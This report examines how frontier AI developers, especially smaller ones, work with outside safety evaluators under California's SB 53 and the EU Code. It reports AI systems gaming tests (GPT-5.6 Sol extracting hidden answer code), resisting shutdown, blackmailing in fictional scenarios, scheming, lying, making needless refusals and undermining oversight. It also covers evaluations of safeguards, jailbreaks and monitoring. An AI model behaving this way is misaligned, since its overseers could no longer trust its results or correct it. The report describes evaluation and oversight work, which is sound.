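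SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but it puts pressure on large developers to do so by making them disclose if they involved no outsiders. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes an audit requirement that would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left it out. California set standards for third-party audits in September 2026, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

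A frontier developer with revenue below the law's limit has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it need not disclose anything about outside evaluators. Money from investors doesn't count toward the limit, so a startup that has raised billions but has few sales can stay below it. A firm that adapts someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside the law unless its own training uses enough computing power to meet the definition. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require another law.

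The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice is meant for the most advanced models, and the EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. The chapter's text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it meets the AI Act. The act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

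| Computing power used in training | Yearly revenue | SB 53 on outside evaluators | EU Code on outside evaluators, for companies that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | Must describe how it uses them and disclose their involvement | Must use them, with two exceptions |
| More than 10^26 operations | $500 million or less | No duty | Must use them, with two exceptions |
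| Between 10^25 and 10^26 operations | Any | No duty | Must use them, with two exceptions |

A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. It must know the older model well enough to compare the two. The Code assumes it does if the older model is its own, or if it has that model's weights and other necessary details. Published scores for a rival's closed model would probably not be enough. A company with many tested models can therefore use this exception much more easily than a newcomer releasing its first model.

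The other exception covers a company that searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few practitioners available, smaller developers may well rely on this exception.

The Code gives small firms modest relief, including simpler ways of complying and possible exemptions from some reporting. Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, may also ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The office "may provide support or resources" but does not have to, and a company's size does not exempt it from the evaluation.

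### Companies with policies but no published outside test

Signing a code or publishing a policy does not show that an outsider has tested anything. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, includes the Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published safety policies includes Cohere, Magic, the South Korean company Naver and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, but not Mistral. None of these five companies appears to have published a pre-release outside test of dangerous abilities. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, with no startup among them.

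Some of these companies may have commissioned private tests, and some of their models may be too weak to need testing. Their policies still show where an evaluator could help. G42 promises strict measures once a model's abilities "could facilitate" biological threats or cyberattacks. Somebody has to turn that phrase into tasks and a pass mark, which is difficult for a team that has never done it. Cohere's policy focuses on harms such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory results. An evaluator could tell Cohere whether its models have become capable enough to justify covering more harms.

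### Learning from an evaluator, or hiring instead

Amazon's testing improved between its two reports. The first weapons study used 120 questions, and the second had nearly 800 participants. The second report also gave evidence on whether the tests had underestimated the model. Amazon's staff may have learned from METR and Nemesys. But Amazon had already announced in 2025 that its studies would become more rigorous, so it might have made the same improvements alone. No smaller company has published a comparable before-and-after record.

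A developer's staff learn nothing from working with an evaluator if they receive only a verdict. A developer that wants its staff to score transcripts alongside the evaluator should arrange this before the work begins, because evaluators often want to keep their tests secret. The EU Code, for example, forbids signatories from storing or analysing an evaluator's test runs without its express permission.

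Evaluators also cannot freely pass on what they have seen elsewhere. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This should reassure a small company that fears its plans will reach the labs through METR's staff.

A developer whose staff learn nothing from its outside evaluator becomes dependent on that evaluator. Even after three releases, it may have nobody who can produce an evaluation report. If the evaluator then takes on a large assignment at an established lab, the developer must find a replacement or delay its next release. It can reduce this risk by having its staff take part in each test, and by keeping the records and as much of the test software as the evaluator will allow.

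Some critics would rather spend the money on hiring. In the invented example, the evaluator's $400,000 would pay for slightly more than one extra employee for a year. That person would be there every day, know the product and still be around for the next release. But a single employee is unlikely to be expert in all three of biology, hacking and loss of control, and hiring may take longer than the company can wait. A developer with no practitioner should probably hire one first, since otherwise nobody there can tell a good outside report from a bad one. After that, an evaluator adds knowledge of more risks and models than a second employee would.

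### Delay and tests that do not fit

Smaller developers often have little money to spare while a release waits. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for testing most risks, which could delay a release by a month if testing starts only once the model is finished. Tests are often shorter in practice, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. Testers also often share limited access to the model with others and reach their usage caps before they can run large tests. Shorter tests delay the release less, but with so little time and access they are also less useful.

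Starting earlier avoids part of this trade-off. Red Hat, a software company, says testers used a platform from Chatterbox Labs to run automated safety tests on early versions of Amazon's Nova models. This is a vendor's account, and such tests are quicker than studying whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. But an evaluator could also build and debug those harder tests on an early version. If that takes 15 of the 20 days, only five days of work remain to repeat the tests on the finished model. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, shares METR's view that testing should begin well before release.

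Standard tests may also miss what matters about a specialised product. In July 2026, Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, built its own benchmark for a set of open-source security models because it had no better way to measure them. Amin Karbasi, its chief AI scientist, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking". He said that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it.

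Cisco had good reason to build its own benchmark. A security model is meant to find flaws, so a high score on a general hacking test does not show whether the model is dangerous or just good at its job. Cisco also knows best what its customers will ask the model to do. But an internal benchmark doesn't let outsiders compare the model with others, and Cisco chose both the questions and the standard for success. Axios mentions no outside test of these models. An evaluator could have run general hacking tests alongside Cisco's benchmark to measure how much the models would help an attacker.

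### What stays with the developer

Even a developer with excellent outside help must still decide whether to release a model. METR told Amazon that Nova 2.0 Lite had not reached one threshold. Amazon had to combine this with the findings on weapons and its own hacking tests, judge whether its safeguards were adequate, and accept responsibility for the result. The EU Code also leaves the company to decide whether the risks are acceptable. An evaluator that made the release decision would find it harder to criticise the release afterwards.

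A smaller developer cannot hand over all of its daily monitoring. A contractor can supply a filter or review a sample of flagged requests. But most evaluators see a model for only a few weeks, and new ways around its safeguards appear for as long as it is in use. Only the developer sees all the traffic and can change the product on the same day. It also decides how many harmless requests it is willing to block, which depends on what its customers will tolerate.

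Incidents leave even less time to bring in outsiders. Under SB 53, a frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An evaluator's staff may be busy with another company's test that week, so the developer needs its own people on call, complete logs, and someone with the authority to shut the model down. Outside investigators can later help establish what happened, as METR and Redwood did for OpenAI.

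The developer must also make any repairs, because they mean changing the model or the systems around it. When Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite could help with planning radiological attacks, Amazon expanded its filters and monitoring. Moonshot had to make its repair earlier, because it planned to let anyone download its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had found in testing that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. As Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

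*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed information about weapons from training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtering cut the models' accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and preserved their useful abilities. A smaller developer can learn such a method from a paper, but it still has to apply the method to its own data and test whether filtering weakens its own model's useful abilities.

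Moonshot measured the effect by giving two versions of its model three attempts at each of a set of tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%. The released version failed twice as often, but a persistent attacker could make up much of the difference with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 54% for the first version and 43% for the released one, which would succeed about 94% of the time if given five attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this.

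Moonshot aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that this claim depends on an internal benchmark, so outsiders could not check it. AISI and CAISI made this kind of comparison for Kimi K3 in July, and an outside evaluator could have done the same for K3.1 Pro before Moonshot released the weights.

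An evaluator could also have tested how well the repair lasts by training the model on security material again and measuring how quickly its hacking ability returned. If it returned quickly, Moonshot could still have changed the model or withheld the weights.

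## How work with an outside evaluator proceeds

Before an evaluator could test how well Moonshot's repair holds up, the two organisations would have to agree on the question the test should answer, what the evaluator may see and what it may publish. These terms limit what anyone can learn from the result, though a developer that has never worked with an evaluator may treat them as formalities.

### From the question to the repair

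A good question for an outside evaluator specifies a threat and the decision that depends on the answer. Asking whether a model is "safe" gives the evaluator nothing definite to test. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, for example, OpenAI asked whether someone could retrain the model to reach the "High" level of ability in biology or hacking.

The question also determines what kind of work the outsiders do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds. An outside group may design and run its own tests or review the company's methods and evidence, and individual specialists may try the model on problems from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, specialists made up their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

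The developer and evaluator then sign a contract, which usually includes a non-disclosure agreement. In the contract extracts that OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, as is anything the evaluator makes or discovers by using the model, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. In one extract, most of the confidentiality ends after two years, but newer models have usually replaced the tested one by then. OpenAI told Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators could freely publish tests of a model that was already public. An evaluator can therefore repeat its work after release and publish the results without asking permission, but by then it has access only to the public version, and the developer has already made its release decision.

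During testing, the model normally stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator sends it requests. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early versions of the model and some of its own results. OpenAI also agreed not to keep copies of requests from testers who needed this, which helps prevent secret test questions from ending up in future training data.

Testing raises questions that only the developer can answer, such as whether its own staff have seen the same behaviour when using the model. METR put many of these into a questionnaire for its assessment of four companies in early 2026. OpenAI updated its answers when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later.

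The evaluator then shows the developer a draft. The developer corrects mistakes and marks confidential passages for removal, and the two sides may disagree about both. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, someone familiar with such dealings told Reuters that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to judging a model's risk. The published report should therefore state whether its conclusions depend on anything the evaluator had to remove. METR's report on the four companies opens with a short statement of this kind.

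OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but further analysis showed that they could. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Britain's AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards and met the company weekly. Regular meetings give an evaluator a chance to check a repair while it still has access, whereas an evaluator that reports only at the end has to take the developer's word that the repair worked.

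### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator's access can range from using the public product to working in the developer's office. The table lists five kinds of access, starting with the one that requires the least from the developer.

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What users and attackers can get from the product | Whether safeguards are hiding a dangerous ability |
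| Model without safeguards | What the model can do with the tools and attempts tested | Whether the safeguards work, unless the evaluator tests them too |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model writes about cheating, or about underperforming on purpose | Anything the model does not write down |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | Whatever the developer left out |
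| Employee-like access | Whether the company's records and practices match its own account | Excluded subjects, and whatever the team has no time to examine |

An evaluator learns most about safeguards by testing the model with and without them. A model that completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts through the public product may be weak, or it may be strong but behind a good filter. If the version without safeguards succeeds 60% of the time, the filter is preventing serious harm, and a new jailbreak would be an emergency. If it succeeds only 3% of the time, a jailbreak would add very little risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave both versions to the organisations that tested for hacking and biological risks.

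Access to a model's reasoning is less useful if the evaluator doesn't know how the developer treated that reasoning in training. If the developer penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model may have learned to leave them out. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids this kind of training. An evaluator can check a developer's claim to avoid it by reading the training records, but has to take the claim on trust if it sees only the reasoning.

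Internal documents have a similar weakness, because the developer selects them. An evaluator with employee-like access can look for records nobody thought to hand over and ask staff what it has missed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that such interviews "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

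Open-weight models don't fit this order neatly, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards but can't see the developer's training records or internal incidents. A developer about to publish its weights therefore gives up little by sharing them a few weeks early with an evaluator, who can then report in time for the developer to reconsider the release.

### A test before release

For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning, and information about AI misbehaviour inside the company. The most laborious part of the work produced no reliable figure for the model's ability because the model cheated so often, so METR had to base its conclusions mainly on other evidence.

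The test did give METR first-hand evidence of cheating, which it could compare with the incidents OpenAI had reported. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A smaller developer should expect such partial results and plan what it will do if the test doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

The terms also affected how much the public could rely on the report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and their review led to no changes in METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

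### Reviews of methods and of risk reports

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss rather than repeat them. The company had retrained the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with the weights. It believed few organisations outside the major labs had the equipment and skill to do the same. Over several weeks, it gave the reviewers records of the tests and details of the retraining.

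METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response to the reviewers' feedback. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's account of the study, reports that the retrained models did worse overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. On biology tests, they roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. The paper says these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

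The reviewers could improve the experiment while it was under way, which a later audit could not have done. But they did not do the retraining themselves, so they could have missed any mistake that did not appear in OpenAI's records. OpenAI also narrowed the review by specifying in advance which kinds of recommendation were in scope.

An evaluator reviewing a risk report examines the company's whole argument. Anthropic's risk reports explain why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model.

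METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because it covered only 16 people. Even if they were a random sample of the staff and all had answered that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job, the result would rule out, at 95% confidence, only that more than about 17% of the staff disagreed. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With 15 answers the limit would be about 18%, so the miscount mattered much less than the size of the survey.

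METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer of a smaller developer's model may have no such evidence, and could then say only that the company has not proved its case.

Anthropic planned to correct the public report, so METR reviewed both the original and the expected corrections, and advised readers to use its review of the original. This is a useful precaution for any evaluator, because if a developer fixes a report before the review appears and the reviewer comments only on the new version, readers never learn what was wrong with the original.

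### Four companies at once

When METR assessed internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, it could read the raw reasoning of each company's most capable internal model. It wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what private information METR could disclose. METR used the approved information to write the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date but had no right to approve it.

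According to METR, the companies gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received in earlier work. The public report could also draw on evidence from all four companies, so it gave a broader view of the industry than a review of any single company.

In return, METR let the companies remove or anonymise facts about themselves. It mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer can't learn from the report which of the four had the weakest protections. METR stood by its conclusions, but asked for clearer rules on disclosure in future assessments.

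### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how. Each company therefore had to negotiate its own terms.

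As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. They worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

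Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share information about architecture, after internal approval, when the need is great enough. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects may not see the embedded team's work.

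Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can remove information in a few narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After that review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

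METR's separate study of research speed at Anthropic shows how much a company may redact. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers move faster would increase the risks METR is worried about. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's view that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Both points are reasonable. A policymaker who needs to know how fast AI is improving gets an independent estimate, but cannot check how METR reached it.

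In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents under strict terms. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that could not leave the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not reveal whether OpenAI had removed anything from that summary.

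OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The agreement with METR covers a very large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The table summarises the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
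| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying the model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

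Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

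This rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and evaluators should check what they hear. But a request for confirmation may reveal who talked, especially if few people knew the information. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Staff who worry about how the company might react therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

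Critics argued that these agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. As thezvi noted, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

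OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group, and Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside evaluators, said they would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Some critics considered the four projects a worthwhile first step. Because OpenAI helped choose the questions, the agreements are closer to specialist reviews than to an inspection, though the answers may well be useful.

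Anthropic's arrangement has drawn criticism too. The company compares it to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit a frontier lab, objected that banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He told Global Security Mag that six people reading as much internal material as an employee receives would spend most of their time keeping up. The comparison also fails because a bank cannot choose its examiners.

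### Which forms suit a smaller developer

A smaller developer cannot expect the attention that METR gives the largest labs. METR lists twelve evaluations done in partnership with a developer, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, it has published two such evaluations in 2026 and four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Other evaluators may have more time, but a smaller developer will still do better with a request that takes little of it.

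| Form | Work involved | Result in the documented case | Realistic for a smaller developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Evaluator builds and runs tests; developer supplies special versions of the model | Evidence of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, but no reliable measure of ability | Yes, on one or two main risks |
| Review of methods | Several weeks of reading and discussion | 17 recommendations on gpt-oss, with changes before release | Yes, if the developer can run the tests |
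| Review of a risk report | Reading, private evidence and questions | Flaws in Anthropic's argument, though METR accepted its conclusion | Yes, with a short report |
| Assessment of several companies | A month of assessment, plus a private report for each company | A public account of internal risk at four labs | Perhaps, as part of a group |
| Embedding | Months of work inside the company, with equipment and staff time | Evaluators can follow up what they find at Anthropic and OpenAI | Only as a short visit |

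A methods review is the best starting point for a developer that already has someone who can run tests. Without such a person, the developer has very little for an outsider to review. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat the computing work, and the developer's staff have to explain each choice. The reviewer should read the test plan before the tests begin, when a mistake can be corrected by email instead of with another week of computing.

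For a specialised risk, the developer could copy OpenAI's use of individual experts. A startup whose model is good at biology might ask five virologists to spend three days each with a version that does not refuse requests. If several of them independently got the same dangerous help from the model, the company would know that it needed a full test before release, though the virologists' scores would not prove that the model is safe.

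A firm that adapts another company's closed model may have trouble arranging either kind of test, because it may have access only through the owner's interface, with the owner's filters in place. It cannot give an evaluator a version without safeguards unless the owner agrees, so it should ask about this before building a product on the model.

Several smaller developers could also take part in a joint assessment, in which they all answer the same questionnaire and the evaluator reports on common weaknesses without naming the companies. This would help the developers more than their customers, who could not tell which company had which problem.

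A long embedding makes little sense for a company with one small model team. A shorter visit could work better there than at an established lab, because one evaluator might need only a week to interview everyone who trained the model. The two researchers who spent three weeks at OpenAI, one from each organisation, are a more realistic precedent than Anthropic's team of six.

### Where the arrangements break down

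The short testing times and shared access that testers described to Axios can quickly weaken a test. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 60 tasks ten times each, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The full test needs 1.2 billion tokens. If the developer allows 10 million tokens an hour, the test takes 120 hours, or five days without a break.

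If three testers split the same allowance equally, each can make only three attempts at each task in those five days. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only a 49% chance in three. If the evaluator also loses two of the five days to technical errors, it can make only two full rounds of attempts, and the chance drops to 36%, so the model would probably look incapable of the task.

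The developer can avoid much of this by giving each evaluator its own allowance and letting it debug its tests on an earlier version of the model. The contract should also provide for more time if the data turn out to be incomplete. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on their Hugging Face investigation, but they found gaps in the data and needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

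A developer may also stop cooperating. In METR's assessment of four companies, any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR offered this option to build and keep working relationships with the companies, which had no legal duty to take part. But if companies with bad results are the most likely to withdraw, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. Readers also can't know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. An evaluator could make withdrawals visible by naming the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

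Employees need to know what they may tell an evaluator. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. He said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for her work and could not get the IT department to remove. All three disputed OpenAI's reasons, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

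OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that their public letter did not mention, and that it does not dismiss people for raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

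Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. The three researchers' letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A smaller developer can do this in a page before the evaluator arrives. The page should list what any employee may discuss, what needs permission and who gives it, and promise that nobody will be punished for an honest answer within those limits.

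The developer also depends on the evaluator to protect confidential information. METR limits who knows about an unreleased model, has new employees practise deflecting sensitive questions, and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its staff also avoid betting publicly on matters they may have inside information about.

METR still had two security incidents in 2026. In March, a researcher's AI-built application accidentally turned off its own login check. An attacker found the application, got an access key by asking an agent running there, and used public models for three weeks. This would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR free credits. METR was slow to notice partly because its staff were used to seeing false usage-limit errors, which are common in tests of unreleased models.

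In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished results that mistakenly included some sensitive material from AI models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR (2026) found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or read anything private. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a head of security.

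These incidents are a reason to limit what an evaluator holds, since even a careful one can make mistakes. A developer can keep an unreleased model on its own servers, issue a separate key for each test and cancel the key when the test ends. It should also set a spending limit, which METR could not do for the stolen key, and monitor usage itself.

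## What an established lab can offer a smaller developer

Established labs probably employ more practitioners than all outside evaluators combined, and few other companies have kept safeguards working on products with millions of users. Much of what the labs know about testing is freely available. Help with a particular company's model is much harder to get, and no lab appears to have publicly tested a smaller developer's model before release.

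### Published methods and free tools

The cheapest help is what labs already publish, including safety policies, system cards and papers such as Anthropic's on its classifiers. In its report on capability tests, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, suggests asking the same question in several wordings, because a single wording may understate a model's knowledge. During training, developers can measure how well a model predicts scientific text, which gives an early sign of its knowledge. They can also save money by running part of a large test first and the rest only if the score comes close to a level of concern.

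The report's list of standard tests will soon be out of date. The report also leaves specialists to judge whether a new ability makes an attack easier, and it does not cover testing new safeguards or monitoring a model after release.

Publishing safety methods has not been enough to bring all developers' practices to a similar standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last, although all three can read the same system cards as everyone else. The index covers more than testing, and a company may get a poor grade because it does not care to do better, so the grades do not prove that these companies lack skill.

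Free software can further reduce the work a smaller developer has to do itself. For example, an engineer at a startup with a new coding agent could run published hacking tasks in Inspect, AISI's testing software, and use METR's Hawk to repeat each one many times in the cloud. In Petri, a tool from Anthropic, one model holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores them for misbehaviour. As a first filter, the startup could use an open safeguard model such as Meta's Llama Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The OpenAI model checks text against a policy the developer writes, so the startup can change its rules without retraining the filter.

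The engineer could set all this up without a practitioner, but would still have to choose the threats, write realistic scenarios and decide how many harmless requests the filter may block. The hardest part is knowing when the software has produced a wrong result. OpenAI and Anthropic both had this problem with their own tools in 2025, when each tested the other's models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

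Labs also exchange unpublished information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share signs of distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Cybersecurity companies have long shared details of attacks in a similar way.

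A smaller developer could use a similar exchange for jailbreaks, since attackers who find a trick that works on one model are likely to try it on others. But the Forum's report on testing mainly describes its members' practices, and the six safety policies it cites all come from very large or well-funded companies. Outsiders receive the finished advice, usually without the failed attempts that led to it. Some developers are also more likely to be discussed in such an exchange than to join it. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using distillation to build a new version of its chatbot.

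### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) and OpenAI in a companion report (OpenAI, 2025).

All the models were already public. The testers reached them through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, and each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depend on that reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

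Anthropic tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini would help with crimes, flatter users, protect themselves from shutdown or undermine oversight. It ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Its main tool was a Claude-based agent that turned 250 starting instructions into long simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, in nearly all cases without information about which model had taken part.

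OpenAI tested the two Claude models on jailbreaks, made-up facts and conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. It also tested them for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor and then lying about it.

| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Simulated users ask for help with serious crimes | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
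| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | About 4% of transcripts for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Fictional scenarios with a motive for blackmail | o3 blackmailed in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for o3 and both Claude models |
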